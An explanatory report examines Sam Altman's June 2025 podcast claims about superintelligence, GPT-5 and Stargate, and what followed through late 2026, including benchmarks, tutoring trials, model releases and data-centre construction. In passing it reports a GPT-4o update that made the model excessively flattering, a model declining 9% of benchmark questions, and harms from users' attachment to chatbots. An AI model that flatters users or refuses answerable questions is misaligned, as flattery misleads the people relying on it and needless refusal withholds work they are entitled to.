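# Sam Altman on superintelligence in the first OpenAI Podcast episode (June 2025), and what happened afterwards

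## The June 2025 episode and the remark about Altman's children

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and co-founded it in 2015. On 18 June 2025 OpenAI released the first episode of its podcast, a 40-minute interview with him. He talked about the company's next model, GPT-5, about AI that would exceed human intelligence, about the data centres OpenAI wanted to build, and about his infant son. Several news sites took their headline from one sentence near the start: "My kids will never be smarter than AI."

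The interviewer was Andrew Mayne, a novelist and magician who had worked for OpenAI as one of its first prompt engineers (specialists in phrasing requests to a model) and later as its science communicator. OpenAI (2025) accurately describes the series as an account of AI "told by the people closest to the work", but that closeness also meant Mayne had little reason to press Altman on a forecast. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* called Mayne's opening question about parenthood a softball.

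ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on large language models. These models learn to predict text during pretraining, the largest stage of training, and the later stages, called post-training, shape their behaviour and skills. Both use compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 when the podcast episode came out in June.

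Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence also come up throughout the interview. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in most or all intellectual work.

OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next* lists the episode's subjects and their starting times. Parenthood came first and took about three minutes. AGI and superintelligence, for which Altman proposed scientific discovery as the test, took another three. He and Mayne then discussed Operator and Deep Research, two OpenAI tools that carry out tasks on the web, as well as GPT-5 and the naming of models. They spent the most time, about eight minutes, on Stargate, the data-centre programme. They also covered users' privacy and a lawsuit by The New York Times, possible advertising in ChatGPT, and a future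 OpenAI device.

### Parenting with ChatGPT

*OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Altman announced his son's birth on 22 February 2025. He told Mayne that he had consulted ChatGPT "constantly" in the first weeks and was now asking it about developmental stages. He said people had obviously raised babies without it, but "I don't know how I would have done that."

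Mayne then recalled a father who got tired of talking about Thomas the Tank Engine and let his child talk to ChatGPT's voice mode instead. An hour later, the child was still talking. Altman replied, "Kids love voice mode," according to Silberling (2025) in *‘Kid-pilled’ Sam Altman ‘constantly’ asked ChatGPT questions about his newborn*.

This exchange drew most of the criticism. TechRadar's writer, himself a parent, noted that OpenAI's own guidelines say ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and that children who want to discuss Thomas the Tank Engine are usually younger than that. Silberling added that ChatGPT then had no vetted mode with parental controls, whereas human teams make the television programmes that parents already worry about. She was milder about Altman's own use of ChatGPT. She noted that parents have long typed panicked questions into Google at night, and doubted that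 a chatbot was much worse than a parenting group on Facebook.

Altman himself gave a reason for caution in the same episode. He said people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT", although AI hallucinates, meaning that it produces false statements as fluently as true ones. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said, a remark that Windows Central's *Sam Altman says people have a high degree of trust in ChatGPT* used in its headline. This warning is in tension with the parenting advice, because a new parent with a crying baby has little time to check an answer and even less knowledge to check it with.

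### The remark and its other versions

Altman had one child when he spoke of "my kids", so his forecast included children he did not yet have. He then said they would grow up "vastly more capable than we grew up" and be "really good at using AI" (Freedman, 2025, *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*). He did not think they would "ever be bothered by the fact that they're not smarter than AI". He added, "I suspect this is not all going to be good," a reservation that many of the headlines left out. He expected some people to form "somewhat problematic or very problematic parasocial relationships" with AI, meaning one-sided attachments like those viewers form with actors they have never met. He thought society would have to work out new guardrails, but that the benefits would still be tremendous.

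He had used nearly the same sentence in January 2025, before the birth, on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast, *Re:Thinking*. They were discussing which human abilities the economy would keep rewarding. Altman thought "raw, intellectual horsepower" would count for less, and that finding the right question would matter more than finding the answer. *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) quotes what he said next: "My kid is never gonna grow up being smarter than AI." Altman said children would find this natural, and that it was "only weird for us in this one transition time".

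In July 2025, Altman put it more strongly on the comedian Theo Von's podcast *This Past Weekend*, saying "My kid will never ever be smarter than an AI". Von had asked about university, and Altman answered that his son would probably not go. According to Soap Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says his son probably won't attend college*, Altman also said that children born a few years earlier "had a brief period of time" in which they could be smarter than AI, and that his son would not have even that. Shorter reports left this out. Scary Mommy's *Touch Grass, Sam* reports that in December he told the host of *The Tonight Show* he felt "kind of bad" about asking a "genius-level intelligence at everything" parenting questions.

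The July detail shows that he was comparing the child at each age with the AI of the same year. An AI would outscore a toddler on any written test, so the forecast means little for the early years. It becomes meaningful from about 2043, when the child will be an adult.

In the June version, Altman combines that forecast with two others: that children will become more capable by using AI, and that they will not mind being outdone by it. Any of the three could be right even if the others are wrong, and testing each one requires different evidence.

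### Whether AI stays ahead

A claim about a whole lifetime cannot be confirmed in 2026, though it could in principle be refuted in the 2040s if ordinary adults still did some important kind of thinking better than the best AI. Whether that would count against Altman depends on what he means by "smarter", which he did not define. He might mean knowledge and reasoning on questions that have known answers, how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar task, or judgement about what is worth doing. The late-2026 evidence differs sharply across these three meanings.

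AI is now well ahead of any individual at answering questions with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in so many disciplines that no one person could answer most of them. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the month of Altman's first remark, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reported a score of 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

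Part of the rise comes from tools, since Fable 5.2 could use aids such as web search. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Because tools added only about eight points, most of the rise comes from the models themselves. Refusals can also lower a score. The earlier Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

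Until recently, people seemed clearly better than AI at learning unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player must discover the rules by acting. Human testers showed that every game was solvable, but no leading AI model reached 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, using an OpenAI adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning available from one move to the next. On 96% of the levels it completed, it needed fewer actions than the median person. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in using fewer actions, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it calls the result "a material milestone". The median person is arguably a fairer comparison for Altman's remark than a panel of professors, because he was talking about children in general. However, the run took far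 more computing than a person needs to learn such a game.

The evidence on judgement points in the opposite direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs that researchers labelled with strong confidence. It estimates that a human expert would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

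Newer models still score well below humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck alone shifts a score by about five percentage points in either direction, so the decline since August may be due to chance. The gap between the models and humans is too large for chance to explain.

*TASTE* is difficult to use against Altman, however, because Baig and colleagues measure agreement with human preferences. A model that judged research better than the experts would therefore lose marks wherever it differed from them. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the conditions gave neither people nor models enough resources for a considered opinion.

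*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of the problem. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right topics and methods but seldom the concrete plans. Experts who did not know which texts came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the widest gap on chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. If the models had been seeing opportunities that people missed, one would expect some of those ideas to rate well. The comparison favours people in one respect, because published papers have usually passed a selection process that the proposals had not.

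By late 2026, Altman was already right if being smart means answering hard questions, and probably right if it means mastering a new game. If it includes knowing which problem to work on and how to attack it, experts were still ahead. The comparison Altman proposed between his son and AI can't be made until his son is about 18, in 2043. The experts' lead in 2026 is weak evidence that people will still be ahead then, given how quickly they lost their lead in the other two abilities.

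### Whether children become more capable

Altman's second forecast is easier to study, because schools can run experiments now, but "capable" is also ambiguous. In a sceptical article on the episode, PC Gamer granted that people will get better at using AI but asked whether the people themselves will be more capable. Someone who has always had help with writing may produce excellent pages but be unable to write alone. A fair test would therefore measure young people both with and without the tool, over years. Altman would be clearly right if those who grew up with AI did better in both conditions than similar children who did not, but his forecast would be harder to defend if their unaided skills fell. He could still reply that unaided skill no longer matters, as with long division.

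Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 give early, conflicting evidence. Google DeepMind published the most favourable in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Teachers there led classes in using a tutor built on Google's Gemini model for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress, and enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The stronger pupils gained most. A replication would be useful because Google makes the tutor.

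Oreopoulos and Low tested the exercise site Khan Academy with an added AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *One Click Away*, their August paper, reports small gains, similar to those from the site without the tutor. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, so the result is better evidence of whether children will choose to use one than of how it affects those who do.

The least favourable result concerns older students. Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors at a US university. They reported in October, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. That drop would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

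The gain came where a teacher ran the sessions, which fits the idea that supervision matters. But the trials also differ in country, age, subject and product, so they cannot establish why the results diverge. None followed anyone for more than a small part of a childhood, and none involved children as young as Altman's. For that age, Freedman cites Ying Xu of the Harvard Graduate School of Education, who has found that AI companions that ask children questions can improve comprehension and vocabulary. Xu cautions that AI could also hinder language and social development, because it cannot fully reproduce the back-and-forth of talking with a person. These studies don't come close to supporting "vastly more capable", though the Sierra Leone result shows that a large benefit is possible.

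### Whether they will mind

Children born in 2025 are still too young to be asked whether AI's superiority upsets them. Surveys in the late 2030s could answer the question, especially if they distinguished indifference from resignation. Until then, Altman's case that children won't mind rests on familiarity. In the podcast he described a video of a toddler tapping the cover of a glossy magazine as if it were a screen. Children born now, he said, will think "the world always had extremely smart AI". Chess offers some support for his view. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and children still take up the game without visible distress. But people play chess for its own sake, and few depend on it for a living.

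In July, Von asked what would become of human purpose if AI took over the work that provides it. Altman replied that people have always found a way to put themselves at the centre of the story and will continue to "feel like the main characters". *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his answer at length.

*On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes the inference. Earlier technologies took over particular tasks and left people other tasks to move to, whereas Altman was describing a system "smarter than you are" that could soon do his own job. The essay argues that if he believed that, he could not also assume that life would go on as before with better tools. On this view, feeling like a main character would do little to make up for no longer being one. The objection shows that even if Altman's children are content, their contentment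 would not prove that things had gone well for them, though it does not show that they will be unhappy.

Altman also told Von that he had "super deep worries" about what technology was doing to children, and named the endless feed of short videos, which he suspected of affecting brain development. When he warned about parasocial relationships, there had already been cases of harm. Freedman recounts the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had fallen in love with a chatbot, and a warning from the non-profit Common Sense Media that nobody under 18 should use such platforms. OpenAI learned within two months that adults were susceptible too, when users protested its withdrawal of a model called GPT-4o.

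## GPT-5 and its successors, August 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because it wanted GPT-5, the model Altman had discussed on the podcast, to replace almost every other model in ChatGPT. When Mayne asked him in June for a release date, Altman said "Probably sometime this summer" and "I don't know exactly when," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*. He was even less definite about what would earn a model the name GPT-5. When Mayne asked whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a really good GPT-4.5, Altman said "Not necessarily." OpenAI had been debating whether to "turn up the big number on new models" or to keep improving a model under its existing name, as it had with GPT-4o.

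That was less evasive than it sounds. Version numbers used to follow pretraining. "We would train a model and put it out," Altman recalled, and then OpenAI would train a new big one. A pretraining run is slow and expensive and produces one base model, so a new number meant a new base. But a company can repeat post-training on the same base as often as it likes, and each round can add skills or change the model's tone. After several rounds, a model may differ more from its first release than from a successor with a higher number. Users had already seen an update change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes one from earlier that year that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the company quickly rolled back.

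*Sam Altman Just Revealed OpenAI's Roadmap* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman also called the choice of models in ChatGPT a "whole mess". The menu included GPT-4o and o4-mini, different kinds of model with confusingly similar names. He wanted to get back to a simple progression from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so Altman was right about the date. The forecast was easy for a chief executive to make seven weeks before the launch, although *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that he had announced another delay as recently as April.

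GPT-5 was a system in which a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, took the harder ones. A router chose between them for each request, based on the type of conversation, the difficulty, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on evidence of its mistakes, including cases where users switched models by hand. Once someone reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. The *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI's technical and safety summary, describes a plan to combine everything in a single model "in the near future".

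OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Both were records at the time. GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% less output, but the improvement was clearest in reliability. On typical ChatGPT requests, GPT-5's answers when using reasoning were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from questions that depended on them, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but the reliability results are relevant to Altman's remark in June that people trusted ChatGPT too much.

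### The return of GPT-4o

Many users had a much worse first impression. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman admitted that the router had been broken for a good part of the launch period and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. When a router chooses the model, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or the request went to the wrong one. Altman promised to show users which model was answering. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router for much of the anger, though she thought routing might still be the future of AI.

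Users also complained of short replies, tight usage limits and a lack of personality, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, so users could not switch back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes. Its writer, who had suffered from anxiety and depression, credited GPT-4o with helping in "some of the darkest periods of my life".

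Altman gave way on 8 August and promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he told reporters at a dinner that week (The Verge, quoted in Fortune, 2025). About an hour before the dinner, OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to give it some of GPT-4o's "warmth", according to OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*.

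Users could tell GPT-5 from its predecessors immediately, which answered Mayne's question, but many of them recognized it by its manner. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged it clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, but these improvements did little to calm the protest. OpenAI had made part of the change in manner deliberately. It had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them, and it acknowledged on its launch page that such cuts can make users less satisfied. Some of the warmth that people missed may therefore have been flattery.

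Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o again, as Willison recorded. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so 15 days later, on 13 February. When it retired o3 later that year, it gave users 90 days' notice.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released models under nine more version numbers in the fifteen months after GPT-5. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its launch pages. The months given for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are when GitHub's coding assistant received them, according to lzwjava's *GPT-5 Series Release Timeline 2025-2026*. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* places GPT-5.5 two months before GPT-5.6. The date for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

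| Date | Release | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast model, reasoning model and router |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Tone and thinking time changed under the same number |
| February–March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Separate models for coding and for fast replies |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Combined advances in reasoning, coding and work with tools |
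| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The fast version got a new writing style in May |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Limited preview; Sol reached ChatGPT on 9 July |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest training run to that date |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Terra followed later |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Astra for the hardest projects, Sol for everyday work |

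OpenAI's models changed in small steps, as Altman had expected, often without a new version number. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning version because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which it restored on 4 February. On 10 February, it gave the fast version of GPT-5.2 a more measured tone.

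A new whole number still marked a bigger change, however. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 specialised processors in Texas. This is close to the old pattern Altman had described, in which a new big model got a new number. Techzine, an IT news site, similarly argued that the name GPT-5 had signalled a change of method, whereas GPT-5.6 had not brought a comparable breakthrough.

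The apparent size of the step to GPT-6 depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in ChatGPT eight weeks earlier. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, it rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks with many steps, it rose by 5.7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra then gained almost as much, another 5.2 points, at less than a third of the cost, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

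### Choosing a model

OpenAI did not deliver the simpler menu that Altman wanted. In its workplace guide, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company wrote that users "don't need to choose the 'right' model". Within a week, it had brought an older model back to the menu in response to the protests. The fast and reasoning models were still separate in March 2026, when ChatGPT offered GPT-5.3 Instant alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking. *OpenAI Introduces Enhanced Model Picker for ChatGPT* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave paying users six settings in June 2026, from Instant to Pro Extended.

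Later that month the company added names to its model numbers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number marks a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna mark levels of capability and cost that "can advance on their own cadence". OpenAI added Astra in September. Because the levels advanced separately, there was no GPT-6.1 Astra, and for several weeks subscribers had to know that GPT-6 Astra belonged to a more powerful line than GPT-6.1 Sol despite its lower number. Even the ready-made settings in ChatGPT Work, the version for professional tasks, combined a model with a level of effort. OpenAI told some users that they might see "GPT‑6.1 Terra at Medium" in place of "GPT‑6.1 Sol at Light".

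The new names are more orderly than GPT-4o and o4-mini, and the effort settings form a recognisable scale from quick to thorough. Free users also face fewer choices, though partly because OpenAI left them out of releases such as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Altman had wanted a plain sequence of numbers, and paying customers now also choose among named lines. The protests of August 2025 suggest that this is partly because some customers valued having a choice more than they disliked the mess.

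### AGI and the "AGI era"

Altman also said in June 2025 that AI had "well surpassed" the definition of AGI many people would have given five years earlier. The Decoder reports that he still disagreed with people who thought AGI had already arrived, even with o3. He expected that each year "more and more people will think we've gotten to an AGI system".

His claim about older definitions is hard to check because he did not say which ones he meant, and a model could meet one definition and fail another. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, reportedly used profit as the main measure in their contracts, while the ARC Prize Foundation requires a system to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

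On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, company president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. This was a prominent example of the opinion Altman had forecast. "I think it might be about this model," Brockman said, though he left users to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman's view fits the forecast but is weak evidence for it, since he is one person and was promoting a product. A proper test would be to ask similar groups of people the same question every year. Even a clear rise in the share who believe AGI has arrived would not show that it had, because Altman was predicting what people would believe. Such a forecast is fairly safe, because as long as the models keep improving, they are likely to meet more people's standards.

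OpenAI's most striking evidence that day was GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. The same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup. The gap comes from a difference in the harness, the software that shows the model the game's state and passes back its moves.

The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the consequences in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The model had to work out the game again on every turn, and once the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes the earlier record. GPT-5.6 Sol's score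 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, includes both features and produced the 99.9% score. The foundation's results at different settings suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

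OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher figure, because its products retain reasoning in this way and a human player also remembers a plan from one move to the next. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI's launch table was misleading because it set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and disclosed Astra's different setup only in a footnote. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

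That is still a very large gain in two months, and it counts against the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The harness explains why Astra has two scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and scored far below 99.9%.

ARC Prize called Astra's performance meaningful progress but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games are small, with unchanging rules and fixed goals, whereas much human work has none of these features. By mid-November GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, so the test could no longer distinguish the leading models from one another or from AGI.

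Models still had trouble with longer, messier work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers praised GPT-6.2 Astra for finding problems that other models missed, but others saw it get stuck in loops or abandon assignments early. One tester spent days trying to improve a coding project, which ended up performing worse than before. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had probably missed substantial changes it made in the three or four days before the launch.

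## Stargate, from the $500 billion pledge to working data centres

Training a model such as GPT-6 Astra and running it for hundreds of millions of people takes data centres larger than almost any that existed when Altman spoke to Mayne. Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build them. OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced it with President Trump at the White House in January 2025. The companies pledged up to $500 billion by 2029 for 10 gigawatts of capacity. One gigawatt is enough to power nearly a million homes, according to *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025).

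OpenAI's partners cover much of the early cost of Stargate. Specialist developers put up the buildings, and Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, depending on the site. OpenAI pays to use the computers over several years, and has to earn or raise the money to do so. Its largest contract, signed with Oracle in July 2025, covers up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and is worth more than $300 billion over five years, as OpenAI (2025) announced.

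### What Altman said about the money and Musk

Altman argued in the episode that more compute would let OpenAI offer far more than it could at the time. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, had already claimed that Stargate's partners lacked the capital for the project. Altman replied that they did have the money, though it wasn't "sitting in a bank account", and that they would spend it over a few years. He was not worried about funding, according to the investor site Barchart. His answer was reasonable, since builders normally finance large projects in stages, but staged financing also meant that nobody could check his answer in June 2025.

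Altman was angrier about Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners were planning a data centre called Stargate UAE with the Emirati AI company G42. As they were completing the agreement in May 2025, Musk, who had been advising Trump, reportedly warned G42 that the US government would not approve the project unless xAI had a part in it. Altman told Mayne he had not expected Musk to "abuse his power in the government to unfairly compete", and added, "I regret to say that I was wrong on that." He thanked the administration for standing up to the pressure.

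The project went ahead without xAI, so Musk did not get his way, but we can't tell from that how hard he tried. A warning that approval would fail could be a threat or a prediction, and Altman, as a competitor, had good reason to take it as a threat.

### Seven sites in the United States

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five US sites in addition to the first one in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI said the new sites, together with Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. It said it was "ahead of schedule" because it expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Securing capacity means agreeing on sites and contracts, but building the data centres takes years longer.

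A site in Michigan followed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and public records, found work under way at all seven sites in April. Epoch projected that they would together exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, close to the peak demand of New York City. The table gives the power each whole site would use and what Epoch could see there in the spring.

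| Site | Developer | Planned gigawatts | State in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | Two of eight buildings running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | Roofing of the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | 1.2 | Steel frame and roofing of the first building |
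| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 | Some cleared land |

Epoch thought 2029 was still achievable, but the two SoftBank sites were well behind OpenAI's announcement. In September 2025, OpenAI had said that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by March 2027. In April 2026, Epoch saw no large-scale data-centre construction at Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for AI servers. Milam County had no computers running in July, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* estimates that the whole site will not be operating until the end of 2028. That date is deliberately cautious, since comparable sites suggest about the start of 2028.

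The builders have accepted higher costs to finish sooner. At least three sites will burn natural gas in their own power plants to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. At least six will cool their chips with water in a closed loop, which prevents evaporation but uses more energy. These choices address some local objections but raise others. Goldman reports complaints about air quality, tax breaks, and how few permanent jobs the sites create. The New Mexico site would employ 2,500 people during construction and 800 afterwards. Lordstown has since banned further data centres.

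OpenAI also dropped its plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and by April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made an agreement with Crusoe for the 900 megawatts next door, which suggests that a lack of demand for such sites was not the problem.

### Abilene, from one building to eight

Abilene is the only US Stargate site with working computers. Crusoe began clearing land there in May 2024, eight months before the White House announcement, so Stargate started with a project already in progress.

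Epoch AI measures the site's compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. It converts newer chips by comparing their highest speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which Epoch counts as about 127,000 H100-equivalents. The figures below come from Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026.

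| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | A building filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | Epoch's estimate of the fitting-out time |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
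| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Epoch's estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Compute at Abilene grew about eightfold in just over 13 months, as the site went from one building to eight of the same size. The date for the eighth building is the least certain. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings to OpenAI, and gave no date for the other two. Epoch noticed that the eighth building looked in March roughly as the third had looked the previous September. The third took about seven more months to start running, so Epoch estimated that the eighth would also take seven.

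A similar judgement proved wrong in the spring. On 17 April Epoch AI put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts because four buildings looked complete. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, and Epoch corrected its figure to 0.3 gigawatts. Satellite images can show a building's roof and chillers, but not whether the computers inside are switched on. Even if the last two buildings are late, Abilene has about six times the compute it had in September 2025.

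Oracle's 200 megawatts and Epoch's 0.3 gigawatts are the same capacity measured in two ways. IT power is the electricity used by the computers. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and everything else on the site, and in the Texas heat it is nearly 50% higher. Abilene's full 824 megawatts of IT power corresponds to about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. Companies have sometimes reported one and sometimes the other, so a site can seem to grow by almost half or shrink by about a third when only the measure has changed.

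Epoch estimates that the eight buildings and their contents cost $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion pledge. Abilene accounts for a larger share of the promised 10 gigawatts, 12% if that means facility power and 8% if it means IT power. The cost estimate excludes any money the partners have already spent on unfinished sites, and it does not come from Oracle's accounts.

Power is also an imperfect measure of compute. Epoch expects the Milam County site to use about as much IT power as Abilene (857 megawatts) and to cost about as much ($32.5 billion). But it projects almost 2.5 million H100-equivalents there, because chips in 2028 should do far more work per watt. Most of Stargate's compute would therefore arrive late in the programme, and the partners could miss the 10-gigawatt target and still provide more computing than anyone in January 2025 would have expected from 10 gigawatts.

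### The Abu Dhabi site

Progress has been slower in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, and war has changed the plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 1-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for access to Nvidia chips and other US technology.

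The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE was a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The country was likely to build a network of data centres in different places, some perhaps underground or inside mountains, instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometres. The $30 billion first phase would continue at its existing site, with added protection from drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing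 as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

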